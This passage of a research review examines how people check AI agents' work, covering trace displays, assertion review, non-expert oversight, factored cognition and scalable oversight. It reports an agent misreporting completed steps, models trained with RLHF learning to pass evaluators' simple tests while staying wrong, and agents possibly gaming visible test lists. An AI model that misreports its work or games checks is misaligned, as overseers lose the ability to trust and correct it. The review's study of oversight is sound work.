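The coding tasks each produced one short function, but an agent that researches a question on the web may leave dozens of steps and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked employees at a large technology firm to review such records in three studies of 12 people each.

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer afterward.

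Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else. An error such as an estimated price takes up very little of it. The agent's account can also be wrong. One user believed a log that said the agent had added three items to a restaurant order, although the browser showed only two. A trace also records only what the agent did. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent often failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, and a list of completed steps would not show which recipes it had missed there.

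A summary is quicker to read but can leave out the step that went wrong. The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants had to say whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could still open the full trace:

| Display | What it showed | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions as linked boxes | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
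| Citation | A short written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible series of actions but not whether each one succeeded. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a similar shortcut when they assumed the agent had followed its plan. With the specification, users instead check whether the answer meets each requirement. The specification also lists choices the user may not have known about, such as the assumption that a museum membership needn't cover guests.

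The specification's better result is only weak evidence that it works better than the other displays, because each display came with its own three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. Participants also took about two minutes longer with it. Some found it confusing because they couldn't see how the parts fitted into the agent's work, and they opened the full trace more often than with the other displays.

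For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the trace, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

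Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them find more errors. The gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary trace.

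When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A reader could easily mistake that tick for an independent check.

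With only 12 participants, the effects on speed and confidence are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the speed gain runs from a large improvement to a slight slowdown, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. The results show why ease of review is a poor measure of a display. Participants liked the links and navigated faster, but they missed the same number of errors.

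They also tended to check what was easy to check. Many confirmed the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot but missed an error in another part of the task. Like the programmers who reran the supplied example, they did check the work, but they checked for the wrong problem.

### Approving a plausible test

Reviewers could avoid reading all the code if the agent also wrote a short statement of what the code should do. One such statement is an assertion, a line of code that reports an error if a stated condition is false. Once a reviewer approves the assertion, the computer can check the program against it, but this works only if the reviewer can tell whether the assertion is right.

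*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a description of its purpose and an assertion written by a language model. They had to decide whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In the most extreme example, a function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would report an error when the function worked properly. Only 10% of programmers spotted the mistake, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

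Written explanations didn't help programmers judge assertions on average, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Programmers did worst with explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions, judging 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when they had no explanation, though that difference could be chance. They were also more confident with these incomplete explanations (4.25) than with none (3.99). A fluent explanation can apparently make people feel that they understand something without helping them judge it.

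Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Developers did well when they could compare the description and the assertion one condition at a time, because a missing condition stood out. They also looked for counterexamples, inputs that would make a correct function fail the assertion. But in 14 of the 18 cases where they used a counterexample to reject an assertion, they already suspected a fault, so they were less likely to look for counterexamples to assertions that seemed right.

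In the larger experiment, neither programming experience nor Python skill predicted how accurately participants judged assertions. *Looks Fine to Me* found that more skilled participants did better at repairing silent defects. The results may differ because judging an assertion takes one decision about a single line, while a repair involves choosing a test, running it and rewriting the code, and skill may matter more for those steps. Alternatively, the skill difference in *Looks Fine to Me* may be partly due to chance, since it depends on so few beginners and experts.

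The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Newer models probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but that doesn't mean people have become better at spotting them. Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, so the programmers saw far more of them than they would in most real work.

### The effort of checking

Developers interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said their effort had shifted from producing code to checking and justifying it. One said they had to go through the AI's results line by line because they were accountable for them.

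People may not notice how much effort it takes to check an agent's work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short pieces of code, with and without a chatbot to explain them. A small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more mental effort. With the chatbot, responses were 11.2% slower, but the students didn't rate the work as harder. Their responses were still 6.9% slower during a quiz afterwards, without the chatbot.

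The students scored close to the maximum on the quiz either way, so the extra effort brought no measurable gain in understanding. Harder code might have shown a benefit. The students were also novices reading short examples rather than reviewing an agent's finished work, so the figure is weak evidence of the effort required in a real project.

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the burden of checking more directly. They had 60 people complete three Python tasks and compared working alone with three ways of getting AI help. They combined failed runs, the time before the code first ran, rewriting, pauses and switches between activities into an index of "verification load". According to an online review, AI help reduced workload and improved speed and correctness, but stress and fatigue rose across the tasks, and verification load accounted for part of the rise. The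 review doesn't give the size of these effects. Also according to the review, most of the evidence comes from a single session, so the study doesn't show whether people adapt over weeks of use.

Fan and colleagues count pauses as part of the burden, while in *Looks Fine to Me* people who repaired a defect spent more of their time not typing. Both can be true if the thinking people do to find errors also tires them. A tool that removed every pause might then make reviewing more pleasant but less effective. It would be better to save people effort on generic checks so that they can spend it on the risks that matter.

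### What makes a check diagnostic

A check is diagnostic if its result would probably be different when the error is there. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains a particular error, *e* the chance that the check raises an alarm if the error is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. If the check raises no alarm, the chance that the error is there is

*p* × (1 − *e*) / [*p* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)].

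Suppose there is a 10% chance that the billing code ignores refunds. If the reviewer reruns an example with no refunds, the code passes whether or not it has the fault, so the chance of a fault stays at 10% however many times the reviewer repeats the test. If the reviewer instead enters a $40 charge and a $40 refund, and that test exposes the fault 95% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm, a pass reduces the chance of a fault to about 0.6%.

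The programmers who judged assertions were much closer to the useless test. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions but also 26% of the correct ones. If one assertion in ten were wrong, about 7% of those they approved would be wrong, so their approval would be some evidence that an assertion was correct, but much weaker evidence than their confidence suggested.

To design a diagnostic check, the reviewer can start with a requirement and ask what mistake would break it but still pass the existing tests. They then choose an input for which the correct code and the mistaken code give different answers. For the timetable, that input is one class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven. A relevant test can still miss the mistake. For example, a test with a cancelled charge checks a real billing rule, but code that ignores refunds can pass it.

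Writing down the expected answer before running the test makes the result harder to misread. It also helps to look for counterexamples when the work seems right, since developers in the think-aloud study mostly used them when they were already suspicious. When the agent reports a fact, the reviewer should check it against a source outside the trace, because a green tick may only reflect the agent's mistake. For the aquarium passes, that means opening the aquarium's price page and looking for the child's ticket.

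Concrete tests can also make reviewing easier. In a user study in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who judged AI-written code using generated tests reported less mental effort than those without them. The paper suggests that the tests gave them something definite to reason about and left fewer pieces of code to judge. An agent can therefore help by proposing tests, as long as the reviewer works out what each test would reveal and what the tests leave uncovered.

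The office manager could run such tests in a few minutes. But he is unlikely to think to check whether a refunded customer gets a payment reminder unless he knows that the program uses the payment records to select who gets one.

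## Judging work outside one's own field

The office manager would recognise the fault at once if someone showed him a payment reminder sent to a refunded customer, but he has no reason to look for one. Non-experts often fail in this way, before they have any result to judge.

### What expertise adds

The firm's developer knows that a payment service sometimes sends the money but loses its connection before confirming, and that a badly written program will then try again and pay twice. She therefore knows to check for this, and she can do so by cutting the connection on a test copy just after the program requests a refund. If the log then shows two requests, she can compare their reference numbers. Matching numbers are probably harmless, because many payment services ignore a repeated reference, but different numbers probably mean two refunds.

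Experts also notice what is missing. The new code might not record which clerk approved each refund, which the firm will need to know if money disappears. The office manager can't discover this omission by looking up unfamiliar words in the agent's report, because the report never mentions such a record.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and concludes that people need solid knowledge of a field before they can step in when an automated system fails. Without it, they tend to treat surface features, such as fluent writing or citations, as signs of accuracy. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, like the developer who shipped a feature in Go, a language new to them. A neighbouring field may be riskier than a distant one, because a reviewer who can follow most of the words has less reason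 to call for help. However, this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

The main reason to hope that people can supervise agents more capable than themselves is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd. But if an agent proposes 83 × 97, a person can check the answer with a single multiplication, without knowing how the agent found the numbers or whether it is usually reliable.

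Now suppose the agent reports that 8,053 has no such factors. This is true, but the checker has nothing to multiply, and the obvious way to check is to repeat the search by dividing by all 24 primes below 90. Claims that something doesn't exist often have to be checked this way, and supervisors depend on many of them. The owner wants to know that there is no way for the program to pay a customer twice and no way for a stranger to read the customer list, and a successful refund doesn't establish either.

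The argument also fails when a result depends on an assumption that the checker can't see. Suppose an agent compares customers who received a new kind of payment reminder with those who didn't, and reports that the reminder raised the share who paid on time from 60% to 70%. This conclusion assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, but staff may have sent the new reminder mainly to their most reliable customers. Someone trained in statistics would ask how staff chose the groups, but an owner without that training could recount the payments, check the subtraction and still accept a false conclusion.

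Comparing a result with a list of requirements can be quick and may take little skill, but knowing whether the list is complete can take as much knowledge as doing the work. The argument that checking work is easier than doing it therefore holds for the comparison, but it holds for checking as a whole only when someone has already made sure the list is complete.

### How far skilled non-experts fall short

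GPQA, a science test released in 2023, measures how well skilled people can make up for missing expertise by searching the web. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that the answers would be hard to find through a web search. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on average. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

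Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Assuming people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-experts, who scored 34%, knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts knew about 53%. This estimate is rough because people can also rule out some options, but it shows how little the non-experts gained from half an hour of searching.

Answering the test's questions isn't the same as reviewing an agent's work. But the questions are multiple-choice, so people only had to recognise the correct answer, and non-experts still did poorly. An agent's answer would usually come with an explanation, which could help or mislead a non-expert reviewer. The questions are also deliberately hard to research, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for most everyday work.

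AI systems have since outscored both the experts and the non-experts. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because the scores no longer distinguish between them. The comparison with humans is loose because the AI figures come from the Diamond subset, 198 questions that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, while the human figures cover the full set.

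The scores still show why a non-expert can't supervise a model by working out the answer and comparing. Suppose the model is right on 95% of questions, the non-expert is right on 34%, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it will be the model about 37 times out of 38. A non-expert who replaced the model's answer whenever they disagreed would introduce far more errors than they corrected. To catch the model's errors, they would need some other sign that an answer was wrong.

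### Answers that look right

A model's training can make such signs harder to find. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Often a separate program trained to imitate human ratings does the scoring. If raters can't tell when a convincing answer is wrong, the model may learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

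*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two kinds of work. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, so hardly anyone could have read one in full. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF training.

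The training scored the reading answers in two ways. One scoring program imitated people's judgements on this particular task, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows what happened to the evaluators' judgements:

| Task | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
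| Reading, task-specific scoring | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general scoring | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In the first reading set-up, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The programmers checked the later programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas those from the earlier model typically failed the first. The training helps to explain this. Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available, and the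 model learned to pass that kind of test. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on testing.

The study's larger claim was that standard training produces this effect without anyone intending it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, gives good reasons to doubt that. They found that the training software had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring program was never given the passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and the scoring program couldn't recognise it, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

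The critics repeated the training with general scoring, but gave both programs the full passage, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model's scores no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They then cut the passage again but kept their other changes. The model learned little, but the original effect did not return. This second test complicates the critics' explanation because it shows that the original result was fragile, but not that the cuts alone caused it.

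Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is reasonable to study, but their paper didn't mention it. The critics also found that the software had cut about a third of the programming problems, and they suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged dense code. The critics didn't repeat the programming training or the human study.

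The critique therefore weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but not the evidence about how well people spot wrong programs. Experienced programmers with ten minutes and a financial incentive accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. Even before RLHF, they accepted about 30% of its wrong programs. Wen and colleagues didn't test less skilled evaluators, who would probably do worse because they couldn't write their own tests.

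### Two research papers and their faults

Research has no answer key, so a reader has to judge whether the method was sound and whether the result is new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They then asked the papers' authors, who were unusually well informed about those questions, to review the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

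One question was whether changing a language model's weights could separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and more credit for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty computing set-ups and wrote complete papers. People fixed a fault in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did none of the research engineering.

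Both papers failed. David Africa gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and Viet Nguyen gave the detector paper 1 out of 6. Their reviews make it possible to ask which faults a non-expert could have found. Kirgis and colleagues didn't show the papers to non-experts, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the reviews:

| Fault | Who could probably have seen it |
|---|---|
| Both papers ran over the nine-page limit | Anyone who knew the limit |
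| The writing was dense and heavily hedged, and one paper had almost no figures | Any reader, though a non-expert might blame their own ignorance |
| A few signals failed to predict errors, so the paper concluded that no such signal could work | A careful reader from any field |
| The personality paper trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Someone who understood both the training and the measurement |
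| It left out a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions | Someone who knew which comparisons the field expects |
| The detector appeared to repeat one earlier method or use part of another | Someone who knew those methods |

A non-expert could have sent both papers back for being too long and unclear, but might then have accepted shorter, clearer versions with the same scientific faults. The agents also listed their limitations in detail, which Nguyen praised, and supplied code to reproduce every result, both of which would reassure a reader. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers more persuasive.

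Nguyen's review also shows how an expert can accept a result but reject the conclusion drawn from it. He knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he believed the experiments. But he rejected the step from those failures to the claim that nothing else could work, calling it "a huge leap". The difficulty is the same as with the factors of 8,053, except that here nobody can list and try all the possibilities.

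The agents had also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the final AI reviews named many of the faults that the experts did. One described the personality traits as "hand-picked", as Africa did. But the AI reviews listed serious faults among many small ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The experts knew which faults ruined the paper, while a non-expert who read the AI reviews would have seen most of the objections without knowing how much each one mattered.

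The agents succeeded where their results were easy to check. A computing job either runs or crashes, so an agent can retry until it runs. Kirgis and colleagues contrast their research questions with tasks that have a fixed score, on which agents have sometimes beaten human experts. In open-ended research, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they settled too early on small or hand-picked datasets.

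Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa said in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, although he added that he wouldn't put this in a review. An independent reviewer might have been kinder about the choice of approach, but the circular measurement and the overlap with earlier methods don't depend on a reviewer's preferences. Another run on the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same failures, though that agent found more realistic data. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

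### Building software without knowing how to program

Many people now supervise work they couldn't have done themselves. In "vibe coding", a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, someone describes the software they want and accepts what the agent builds with little or no review of the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed non-developers, novice developers and professionals about this. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking AI-generated code before using it, but only about 45% of the professionals said they always checked.

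All three groups knew that AI-generated code can be faulty, but less experienced people found the code harder to understand when something went wrong and more often asked the AI to try again than looked for the fault themselves. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an extreme case from another study, in which someone pasted 31 error messages in a row into the agent's prompt.

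Returning an error message to the agent is reasonable, because it gives the agent evidence and the person can see whether the message goes away. But this works only for faults that produce a message, and it doesn't show whether the agent fixed the cause or just stopped the program from reporting it. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues before their coding experiment described much the same habit of judging an agent by whether the end result worked.

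*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) analysed 518 first-hand accounts from 101 sources such as blogs and forums. People described skipping tests, trusting the output without question and asking the AI to check its own work. The review uses the term "vulnerable developers" for people who can build software but can't debug it. People who post about their projects aren't a representative sample, and both this review and the survey depend on what people chose to report, so they are better evidence of non-programmers' habits than of how many faults those habits let through.

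Security faults are especially hard for these users to find because a program can do everything they asked for and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) presents a benchmark for this problem, in which the user requests a feature without mentioning security and the agent has to infer what a safe version requires. In the refund job, the owner would ask for a refund button but probably wouldn't think to say that the program must refuse requests from strangers.

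Some of these faults come from the design of the whole program. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that when an agent builds an application from scratch, it decides the structure and the trust boundaries, which are the points where a program must stop trusting what it receives. Non-experts can put the application online without anyone reviewing those decisions.

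For example, the agent might show the refund button only to staff but let the program accept refund requests from anyone. The owner logs in as a clerk and the button works. She then logs in as a customer and the button is gone, so it seems that customers can't issue refunds. She tested for the right risk, but her test couldn't reveal the fault, because hiding a button doesn't block the request it sends. A programmer would know this and would try sending the request directly.

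### What non-experts judge well

The owner is still the best judge of whether she likes the refund screen, whether the wording suits her customers and whether clerks should need a manager's approval. An expert would usually be wrong to overrule her on these questions. She can also decide that clerks shouldn't have to type a password for each refund, but she may not know how much easier that makes it to steal money.

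*VibeJam* (2026) offers weak evidence that such judgements improve an agent's work. Five computer science students built simple web games, such as snake and tic-tac-toe, with a coding agent. Their games were more enjoyable, more creative and better styled than those the agent made alone. The students could program, so the result doesn't show that a non-programmer would do as well, although judging whether a game is dull doesn't require reading code.

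Non-experts can also judge behaviour they can see, provided they try the relevant situation, as the office manager does when he clicks the refund button twice. But he can't learn from that trial whether the program will slow down with a thousand customers or pay twice when the connection fails.

An expert can help a non-expert check work he couldn't judge alone by agreeing on the tests with him before the work starts. For an office manager checking a refund feature, a developer could list the steps of each test and the expected result. The manager might refund an order and confirm that no payment reminder goes out, refund half of an order and check the balance, and run a small program that sends a refund request without logging in to confirm that the payment system refuses it. He doesn't need to know why these tests matter, because the developer has already chosen which risks to test and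 worked out how to interpret the results. The manager only has to carry out the steps and report honestly what he sees.

The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile gives a rough estimate of the list's value. The office manager's ten-minute check of the refund work saved only 6 minutes on average because he caught one error in ten. If the list helps him catch four in ten, the same check saves 24 minutes, a net gain of 14. If the developer takes an hour to write the list, the total net gain exceeds that hour by the fifth use. The four-in-ten figure is invented, and the list would become less useful as the program changed, but the calculation shows why an hour of expert time may be better spent on a reusable set of tests than on a single review.

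The list is also less useful if the agent can see it. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues studied, the model learned to pass simple tests while its programs remained wrong. An agent that can read the office manager's list may likewise write code that passes those particular tests, even if nobody trained it to do so. The developer can tell the agent every requirement but withhold some test cases. She might tell it that partial refunds must work and give a $40 order as an example, then have the office manager test a $37.50 order.

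## Dividing a judgement into parts people can check

The office manager can't judge whether the refund feature is sound, but the developer's list of tests breaks that judgement into smaller ones he can make. Some researchers hope to combine small judgements in the same way to answer questions that are too large or too specialised for any one person. The research organisation Ought studied this idea under the name factored cognition. Its central hypothesis is that people can solve a complex intellectual task by breaking it into self-contained parts, each of which someone could complete without knowing the whole task. This is stricter than dividing an agent's work into sub-goals, since an agent building a refund button can still read the rest of the program.

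### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a way of training AI. One example is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Nobody can judge this at a glance, and waiting to see how each design works out takes about ten years. But a person could ask which design serves passengers better, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person then weighs the answers, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable.

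The method, iterated amplification, involves a person, H, and an AI model, X, that starts out giving random answers:

1. H receives a question and asks X a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. X answers, and H asks further sub-questions, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the result, learning to give H's final answer directly from the original question.
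5. H starts again with the improved X.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes amplification as a person answering a question with access to a model, which then learns to imitate the two of them together. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train another model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this second model does most of the splitting and combining.

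One test problem shows how X improves. A fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up after 16 shuffles. H can ask where it is after eight shuffles, then where an item in that position would be after eight more. Early in training, X can't answer either question. But H can work out two shuffles by looking up the rule twice, so X learns to do two, which lets H do four, and so on. If each question were split into three, ten levels of splitting would produce 3^10, or 59,049, of the smallest questions. The trained model would answer the original question without going through them.

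X learned five such problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the answers, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a program written for each problem did the splitting instead of a person. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

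### People who see only a fragment

Ought (2018) built an app called Relay to see how people, without AI, would divide a problem if the software didn't impose a structure. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment that followed. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

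One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. Goldhaber later said the results showed little about factored cognition in general, since the difficulty could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

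Ought then switched from doing work in parts to judging it in parts, which is closer to a supervisor's job. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, true or not, from smaller claims and short quotes. Another expert added quotes that undermined the argument. For each step, at least four judges estimated how likely it was to be valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

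| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim, with quotes for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

With the longer arguments, the method judged 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for simply rejecting them all. It rarely accepted a false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The 69% figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining judgements after seeing the data. With another reasonable choice, accuracy fell to 59%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so a small change in the rules changed many verdicts.

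At one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure that it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The opposing expert could respond only with quotes, and no quote could show that the reviewer had never written something.

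Each longer argument took about 32 judgements, for a review that one person could read in a few minutes. The method is very inefficient for film reviews, but Ought wanted to learn whether it could work on material too long for anyone to read. The experiment gives some support for that, though only for arguments of about four steps. Requiring every step to pass also works only if a false argument has at least one step that looks weak on its own, and in a long argument nobody may be able to find that step.

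### Summarising books without reading them

The best-known attempt to apply the idea to a real task is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, which usually took four rounds.

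People taught the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. They compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so nobody needed to read the whole book. That text was a passage of the book in the first round and a set of the model's own summaries in later rounds. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

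To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not been trained on. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like a list of events.

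Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one round to the next. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked to marry her. A person judging the next round's summary would see a marriage proposal in the text being summarised and could correctly approve a summary that repeated it. The mistake could therefore reach the final summary even if every later judge did their job properly.

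Omissions build up in the same way. If, for illustration, each round keeps an important fact 90% of the time, four rounds keep it only 66% of the time, so good summaries of the parts can still produce a mediocre summary of the whole. More training on the upper rounds didn't solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every round.

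Wu and colleagues tested a restricted version of the idea, in which the summaries replaced the book rather than serving as a guide to it. They would have liked the judges to consult the original book when a summary seemed confusing, but their models could process only about 1,500 words at a time, and looking things up would have made the judges' task harder.

The study's method of producing summaries is now mainly of historical interest, because current models can take in a whole novel at once. But a person judging the summary would still need about 12 hours to read the book. Researchers have since tried other ways to supervise work that people can't easily evaluate. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) lists several, including training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements, training an evaluator on easy problems and then using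 it on hard ones, and having AI systems debate in front of a judge.

### What a specialist can rule out

Yin and colleagues' own method divides a judgement by area of expertise, without dividing the task itself. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease. Likewise, when a program fails, the engineer responsible for payments may know only that the fault isn't in the payment code. The method uses such answers to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct answer to most of the questions.

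Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, with one specialist for each answer. The supervisor picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is correct. A "yes" gives the supervisor the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out because the specialist was picked at random.

Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *q* the share of questions on which it picks the excluded answer. When the system is right, it can't have picked the excluded answer. When it is wrong, it has picked one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). So

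*q* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1),

which rearranges to

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *q*.

With four options, a system that picks the excluded option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues use the share of answers that avoid the excluded option, here 90%, and their formula also gives 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

An exclusion carries less information than a correct answer, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. With *n* exclusions, its variance is

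(*A* + *K* − 2) × (1 − *A*) / *n*,

compared with *A* × (1 − *A*) / *n* for *n* known answers. For a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, 300 exclusions give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, and 300 known answers give 2.6. Matching the precision of known answers takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many exclusions. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time.

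Yin and colleagues tried the method on GPT-5-nano, a small model, using tests with known answers. The table covers MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge, MedQA, which has medical exam questions, and the GPQA science test. Each estimate is an average over three runs, followed by the typical standard error of one run:

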